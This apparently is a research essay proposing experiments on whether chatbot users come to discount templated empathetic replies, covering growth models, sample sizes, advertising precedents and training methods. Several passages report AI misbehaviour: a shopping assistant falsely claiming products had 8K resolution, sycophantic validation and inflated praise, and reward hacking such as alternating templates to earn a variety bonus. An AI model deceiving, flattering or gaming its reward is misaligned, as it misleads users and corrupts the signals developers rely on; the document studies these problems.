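A growth model estimates how each group's ratings change over time:

`rating = b0 + b1·T + b2·s + b3·T·s + person effects + error`

T is 1 for someone in the templated group and 0 for someone in the varied group. The session number, s, is 0 for the first conversation.

- `b0` is the varied group's average rating in the first session.
- `b1` is the templated group's lead in the first session. It should be close to zero, because nobody has yet met a format twice.
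- `b2` is the change per session in the varied group, from causes such as boredom with the study.
- `b3` is the additional change per session in the templated group.
- The person effects give each participant their own starting level and rate of change.
- The error covers everything else that affects a single rating, such as a bad night's sleep.

The gap between the groups in any session is b1 + b3·s. If replies lose value as people keep meeting the same format, the gap becomes more negative each time, which makes b3 negative. Suppose that b0 is 70, b1 is 0, b2 is −0.1 and b3 is −0.2:

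| Session | Varied group | Templated group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 0 |
| 10 | 69.1 | 67.3 | −1.8 |
| 20 | 68.1 | 64.3 | −3.8 |

A third of the 5.7-point fall in the templated group's ratings also occurs in the varied group. Without the varied group, researchers might attribute the whole fall to the template. Ratings may also fall because the chatbot runs out of useful general advice. That should affect both groups about equally and so appear in b2, leaving b3 to measure mostly how people react to the repeated format.

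A company might prefer to compare its usual template directly with other formats. Then b1 would probably be positive, because people tend to like the template at first. With a starting lead of 3 points and a b3 of −0.3, the template would lose its lead by the eleventh session and be 2.7 points behind by the twentieth. Its average lead over all twenty sessions would be 0.15 points, which would hide both the early preference and the later penalty.

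Ratings may not follow a straight line. Habituation usually levels off, and a user who recognises the template may lower their ratings all at once. Researchers should therefore also estimate the gap separately for each week. A positive b3 would mean that people were growing to like the template more as it became familiar.

### A switch, a pause and a common set of replies

A negative b3 would show that repetition lowers ratings but not why. To find out, the researchers could randomly divide each group into three after the twentieth session. One third would continue as before for ten more sessions, another third would switch to the other group's kind of reply, and the rest would take a two-week break and then resume.

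At the end, all participants would rate the same ten replies to strangers' messages, two in each format. The researchers would attribute one reply in each format to the chatbot the participant had been using and the other to a different chatbot. Because everyone would read the same text, any difference between the groups must come from their earlier conversations or from chance.

The table shows what habituation and inference (no longer believing the phrases) predict for someone who has had the same format all along.

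| Test | Habituation | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to varied replies | Ratings recover quickly | Ratings stay low, at least for a while |
| Two-week break | Ratings partly recover | Ratings stay low |
| Familiar format, same chatbot | Low ratings | Low ratings |
| New format, same chatbot | Normal ratings | Low ratings |
| Familiar format, different chatbot | Low ratings | Normal ratings |

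The last prediction for habituation is uncertain, because habituation can be specific to the setting where it developed. A new format from the same chatbot is the better test.

Another comparison is between people who switch from varied to templated replies and people who had templated replies from the start. By session 21, both groups have had the same number of conversations and should be equally bored with the study, but the switchers have seen templated replies only about four times, compared with twenty for the other group. If the switchers rate these replies higher, repetition is the likely reason for the difference.

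The researchers should ask what participants noticed only after all the ratings are complete, because asking earlier would prompt participants to look for a pattern. They could begin with an open question, then show several series of replies and ask which is most like those from the participant's own chatbot. If participants rated repeated formats lower but could not recognise them, habituation would be a more likely explanation than discounting.

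### How many people it would take

For a rough calculation, I assume that the smallest effect worth detecting is a b3 of −0.2, or 3.8 points by the twentieth session. I also assume that each person's ratings scatter around their own trend with a standard deviation of 15 points, that rates of change vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.7 points per session, and that a fifth of participants drop out.

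Twenty ratings then give an estimate of each person's rate of change with a variance of 0.7² + 15²/665, or about 0.83. The 665 is the sum of the squared distances between each session and the midpoint of the study. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% threshold, the number of people who must finish in each group is:

`n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.83 / 0.2² ≈ 325`

Allowing for dropout, the researchers would need to recruit about 410 people per group, or 820 in total.

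The required sample size depends heavily on the assumptions. If people's rates of change vary by 1.0 instead of 0.7, each group needs about 525 finishers. If the study lasts ten sessions instead of twenty, each group needs about 1,260, because a slow trend is harder to detect over a shorter period. An effect half as large would require four times as many people.

The later tests also need a larger sample because they divide each group into three. With 820 recruits, comparing the five sessions before the switch with the five after it could reliably detect only a complete recovery. With 2,000, about as many as Kirk and colleagues recruited, it could detect a recovery as small as about 2.5 points, roughly two thirds of the discount.

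### The precedent in online advertising

Google had a similar problem with its search ads. People who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore them, which is called ads blindness, while people who see good ones become more willing to click. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how this learning was measured.

Running an ordinary test for longer was not enough to measure the slow change in people's willingness to click. Changing the ads also affects clicks immediately, and this effect varies with the season and with other changes to Google's systems. The slow change is often much smaller, so these variations can hide it. Hohnhold and colleagues could not reliably correct for them with statistics.

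They changed the design instead, treating two groups differently for up to several months and then giving both the same treatment. Any remaining difference in behaviour had to come from what people had seen before. The common set of replies in the proposed experiment uses the same idea.

That method gives no results until the end, so Google added another group that received the new treatment but had different members every day. It drew each day's members from a large pool of users who otherwise saw the ordinary ads, so they were almost new to the treatment. Comparing them with people who had received it all along gave a daily measure of learning. Across ten changes to the ads, people's willingness to click changed quickly at first and then levelled off.

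Partly because of these studies, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say this benefited both users and the business. A short test might have suggested that more ads meant more money.

Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report in *Focus on the Long-Term* that the relevance of earlier ads and the quality of the pages they led to both affected what people learned and how they later behaved. Similarly, Marta might learn to ignore a chatbot's reassurance if it seldom fits her situation, but pay more attention to it if it usually does, even if the template is the same. Researchers could check whether b3 is more negative for people whose assigned format suited their messages poorly.

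A chatbot developer could copy the daily comparison by giving templated replies for one day to a small random group of users who normally get varied ones. But the sudden change might itself please or annoy people, and it would be hard to find users who had not already seen the usual template elsewhere.

Basse, Ding and Toulis (2019), in *Minimax designs for causal effects in temporal experiments with treatment habituation*, give this comparison a formal definition. They divide the effect of a repeated treatment at a given time into two parts:

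- The instantaneous effect compares people who receive the treatment only at that time with people who never receive it.
- The habituation effect compares people who have received it all along with people who receive it only at that time.

Suppose that in session 20, people who have never had the template rate their replies 68, people seeing it for the first time rate theirs 70, and people who have had it all along rate theirs 65. The instantaneous effect is +2 and the habituation effect is −5, for a total of −3. Newcomers' ratings favour the template even though regular users would be better off without it. Despite its name, the habituation effect includes any effect of past exposure, so it could also come from inference.

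Companies can estimate learning more easily from ordinary experiments, which don't need a group whose members change every day. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a method that Microsoft has used on many such experiments. The method's estimates are more easily distorted by anything else that changes the treatment's effect over time, such as the season. For a chatbot, exam periods and holidays could change what people confide and how much sympathy they want.

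### How often short tests mislead

Experience at large technology companies suggests that the version that does better early in a test usually does better later too. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, including staff from 15 online platforms. Participants thought that benefits rarely turn into harms over time, or harms into benefits. In 200 tests at Netflix, a decision made after two weeks would have matched one made after two months 95% of the time.

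The size of an effect changes more often than its direction. When Pinterest added notification badges, daily use initially rose by 7%, but the increase later shrank to 2.5%. If the template's appeal behaves like this, short-term ratings would overstate its advantage but still rank the responses correctly.

Reversals are more common when a change affects the quality of content. Facebook turned off some of its filters against clickbait and low-quality pages for a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months.

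The badge seems a closer parallel than clickbait, because a templated reply usually contains real advice, while clickbait attracts people and then disappoints them. But stock validation that often misses the point could disappoint people too. Sigerson and colleagues also warn that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects develop over time, and that companies tend to end tests early when the results are very good or very bad. Most of these tests measured activity, which may not reflect how much people value a reply.

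### Behaviour that could reveal a discount

Asking for ratings takes users' time and may affect their answers, so a developer may prefer to watch what people do. Each of the obvious signs has other possible causes:

| Sign of a discount | Other possible causes |
|---|---|
| Users scroll past the opening sentences | They are in a hurry or know that the advice comes later |
| Users ask the chatbot to drop the sympathy | The problem is a practical one |
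| Users disclose less | The trouble is over, or the chatbot already remembers the details |
| Users return less often | They feel better |

The same measures can also miss a discount. Requests to drop the sympathy are the clearest sign of one, because the user states the complaint directly. But if Marta asks once and the chatbot remembers, she has no reason to ask again, so the number of requests falls even though she likes sympathy no better than before.

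People can disclose more to a chatbot while enjoying it less. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, people who discussed personal matters were more comfortable sharing personal information than people who discussed policy. Over the month, this difference grew from 4 points to 9, while personal conversations lost their initial advantage in engagement. People may tell a chatbot more because they have become used to it, or because they have already told it so much.

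Return visits can be misleading for the same reason, since nearly a quarter of participants in that experiment came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Return visits can also respond slowly to changes in a product. Sigerson and colleagues report that on social media, changes in what people see can take about a month to have half their eventual effect on daily use. A company can also raise return visits without improving its product. If it sends everyone a notification every seven days, more people will come back within a week, but coming back within a week will no longer predict whether they stay.

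Template coverage within one user's history measures exposure to the template, not the user's reaction to it. For Marta, it would be the percentage of the chatbot's replies to her that follow the template, which is 100% in her first week. Researchers need this figure because two people with the same number of conversations may differ widely in how often they have seen the template. But if the people who dislike the template most tell the chatbot to stop using it, high coverage will be most common among people who don't mind it. Researchers who simply compare users could then wrongly conclude that exposure makes people like the template more.

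### Ratings after people have acted on the advice

A person may judge a reply differently once they have tried its advice. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension called BITE, built to record this change. It prompts people to rate a chatbot conversation, then checks for an email that seems related, such as a hotel booking after travel advice. When it finds one, it shows the conversation again and prompts them for new ratings.

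Eight people used it for two weeks. They rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Trust changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of them. The change was statistically significant (p = 0.045), but Gebreegziabher and colleagues tested five kinds of rating in a very small group, so it could be a chance result.

The method would also need changes to measure comfort. About 69% of the conversations were about homework, and far fewer were about relationships. Marta may get an email about her father's appointment, but no email would show when she stopped feeling comforted. A lower rating after a bad outcome may reflect the advice or bad luck rather than the sympathy.

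Repeated surveys can also cause the change they are meant to measure. One participant said the surveys made them more aware of how readily the chatbot affirmed them, and that they had decided not to take all its feedback so seriously. In a study of formulaic empathy, this would look like a discount that develops naturally with use. The proposed experiment should therefore include some people who rate only a few sessions, to test whether frequent questions make ratings of templated replies fall faster.

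### Dropout and model updates

People who dislike a template may leave before anyone records their lower ratings. Suppose 80 of 100 people continue to rate their replies 70, while the other 20 would now rate theirs 40 but quit first. The average among those who remain is still 70, but it would have been 64 if everyone had stayed. Researchers can reduce this error by paying people for a final rating even if they stop using the chatbot, and by comparing dropout rates between the groups.

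Short company tests have the same weakness from the start. According to Sigerson and colleagues, they tend to include too many very active users and may miss people who do not visit during the test. Anyone who has already given up on the chatbot would be absent.

Survey fatigue is less of a problem if it affects both groups equally, because it then appears in b2. A model update during the study could be more serious. If the new version asked more questions, ratings might rise because its replies followed the template less closely, and researchers could mistake this for recovery from habituation. The trial should use one version throughout. This is impractical in everyday use, but developers could repeat the same evaluations after every major update, as Anderson and colleagues suggest.

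Existing conversation logs cover more people for longer, but they cannot replace the trial. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares controlled trials, field studies and simulated users. Trials can identify causes, but they lose participants, and people may behave differently when they know researchers are watching. Field studies record natural behaviour without showing what caused it, and companies own most of the data. Simulated users are cheap and safe, but they become less realistic over long periods and can't reveal risks that are absent from their training data. A language model playing Marta in her sixth week could write a convincing complaint about stock phrases whether or not real users had begun to mind them.

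### Training on later judgments

If researchers found that users discount formulaic empathy more over time, a developer would still have to teach a model about it. The developer could give the reward model the replies the user has already received, or a count of how many followed the template.

Given a count of how many such replies each user had already received, the reward model could learn to score a templated reply above the alternative for a newcomer and below it for a long-standing user. The developer would not have to keep the text of anyone's troubles, because software could store each reply as a string of letters standing for its tactics, such as XPVPAE, and delete the words.

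Good labels would be harder to obtain. Paid raters could read a user's history before judging the next reply, but ten similar replies would probably seem more tiresome read in five minutes than received over a month. Users' own choices avoid this problem, but dropout would distort them. Data from a randomised trial would therefore be much better.

Another approach is to collect feedback after people learn how things turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants in two ways. One learned from feedback given right after the conversation. The other learned from feedback that took into account what happened after the customer's decision, as simulated by a language model. AI judges gave the feedback in both cases.

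Liang and colleagues then tested the assistants with 200 people, who asked about products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Afterward, buyers learned whether the product met their needs, and participants rated the service again.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
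| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The assistants received almost identical first ratings, although one was much worse. In one example, a model trained on immediate feedback told a customer that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. This is strong evidence that immediate ratings can hide a large fault and that training on hindsight can help correct it.

The method is less suited to formulaic empathy. A single fact can show a customer that the assistant misled them, and a language model can simulate that fact fairly easily. But Marta discovers that a phrase is stock only by receiving it repeatedly, and nobody yet has good enough data to simulate how she would then feel.

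Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, learn from what users write next. Suppose Marta replies, "Skip the sympathy, what should we ask the consultant?" The software shows her message to the model and recalculates how likely the model would have been to write each token of its previous reply. The training signal for each token is

`log(probability with her message) − log(probability without it)`

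If the probability of "sorry" falls from 20% to 5%, the signal is about −1.39, and training makes the word less likely in similar situations. The advice about the consultant may become more likely at the same time. Because a complaint affects individual words instead of the reply as a whole, this partly solves the problem of identifying which sentence prompted it.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several small models on 14,000 real conversations. One model's win rate on a general test of helpfulness rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its scores for following instructions, creative writing and knowledge also improved. They tested adaptation to individuals only with simulated users. For training models to comfort people, the method's greatest weakness is that many users who are tired of a phrase won't say so. The training data also included only the last five messages before each reply, so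 the method as tested would not detect repetition across separate conversations.

### Penalties for repetition

A developer could instead penalise repetition directly, without waiting for users to complain. Zhan and colleagues trained small models with a reward for quality plus a bonus for using a different mix of tactics from recent turns. They measured the difference with KL divergence, which is zero when two mixes are identical and grows as they differ. They also tried adding a bonus for using a wide range of tactics within one reply, but the first bonus gave the best trade-off without this addition at both model sizes.

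This reward applies within a conversation, but a developer could extend it to a user's last ten conversations by storing the tactics used in each. The model might still find an easy way to earn the bonus, such as alternating between two templates. It might also ask Marta a question because it reassured her last time, even if she needs more reassurance. Any bonus for variety would have to be small enough that the quality of the reply outweighs it.

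Penalising repeated wording is simpler but misses more. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward that discourages replies too similar to a fictional character's earlier ones. If the software mainly compares words, a model could avoid the penalty by rewording the same five moves. *Empathy-R1* (2025) treats generic, frequently used sentences as bad examples and professional counsellors' replies as good ones. That could discourage stock phrases but preserve the order of moves where counsellors use the same order.

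New habits may replace the ones a developer penalises. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) deals with this by adding penalties during training. In a run on counselling conversations, the system had adopted 13 penalties by step 195. They covered inflated praise for ordinary remarks, needless psychological reframing of a simple plan, and replies that turned a conversation into a worksheet. Most of these faults are visible in a single reply, but the system would need to compare many replies to catch a template.

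### Proposals for longer-term alignment

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current training methods do not account for preferences that worsen over time. They want preference datasets that cover longer periods, and they want developers to have measurements of user change that can be turned into rewards. Gebreegziabher and colleagues similarly propose adding delayed ratings to existing tests of models, but BITE itself collects data without training anything.

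Anderson and colleagues are more specific about possible training signals, which they rank by the resources each requires. Features of a single reply that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective, require the least. A model that predicts from part of a conversation how it will turn out requires more. Comparing whole conversations by their later results, such as how much regret people feel, requires the most.

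Easily collected signals miss the same effects of formulaic empathy that ordinary ratings miss. Comparing whole conversations would help only if each comparison covered several conversations. A developer could compare a month of templated replies with a month of varied ones, but each label would take a month to collect. It seems more practical to run a few long trials and use the results to set a small penalty for templated replies than to collect such labels for every training run.

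Anderson and colleagues propose that companies offer an opt-in mode trained for long-term well-being, with follow-up questions days or weeks later. They acknowledge the privacy concerns and say companies should collect as little data as possible. Voluntary participation would protect users, but people who choose such a mode may react differently to stock sympathy from those who don't, so their answers might not apply to everyone else.

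### Whether the template is worth keeping

The template may be good practice. About six in ten of the psychology graduates' replies in the study by Gueorguieva and colleagues used the same opening. People who confided in a chatbot sometimes complained when it skipped straight to solutions. Someone who has just received bad news may need to know that the listener has understood before they can use advice. If a developer penalised that sequence because regular users found it dull, newcomers could get worse support.

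People can also tire of something that still helps them, such as physiotherapy exercises. A negative b3 would mean people enjoyed the replies less, but they might be coping just as well. The trial should therefore also measure how people feel the next day and whether they took a useful step, such as calling the consultant.

This objection is stronger for the order of the moves than for their constant use. When someone is upset, it makes sense to acknowledge the problem before giving advice, but that doesn't mean Marta needs her trouble restated in full every time she asks a short question about it. A developer could keep the acknowledgement but shorten it for regular users, or let them choose.

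More worryingly, the template may protect users, and removing it would take that protection away. A stock phrase can remind Marta not to read too much into the chatbot's reassurance. If a developer trained the model to vary its wording and order while still validating almost everything, she would lose that clue, and the chatbot would seem more discerning without having become so. The BITE participant who became more sceptical after noticing constant affirmation shows that such a clue can be useful.

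Repetitive phrasing is not a reliable safeguard, though. Participants in the sycophancy research rated flattering and non-flattering models as equally objective, so many people evidently miss the clue or ignore it. Very distressed people may be especially unlikely to analyse the order of the sentences. Keeping a chatbot's replies repetitive for everyone would be a clumsy way to warn the few people who notice.

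The proposed experiment could measure this risk. After the last session, the chatbot would praise a job application with obvious mistakes, and the researchers would record whether participants corrected the mistakes before sending it. If people who had received varied replies trusted the praise more, developers would have a good reason to make the model's validation more selective before making it more varied.
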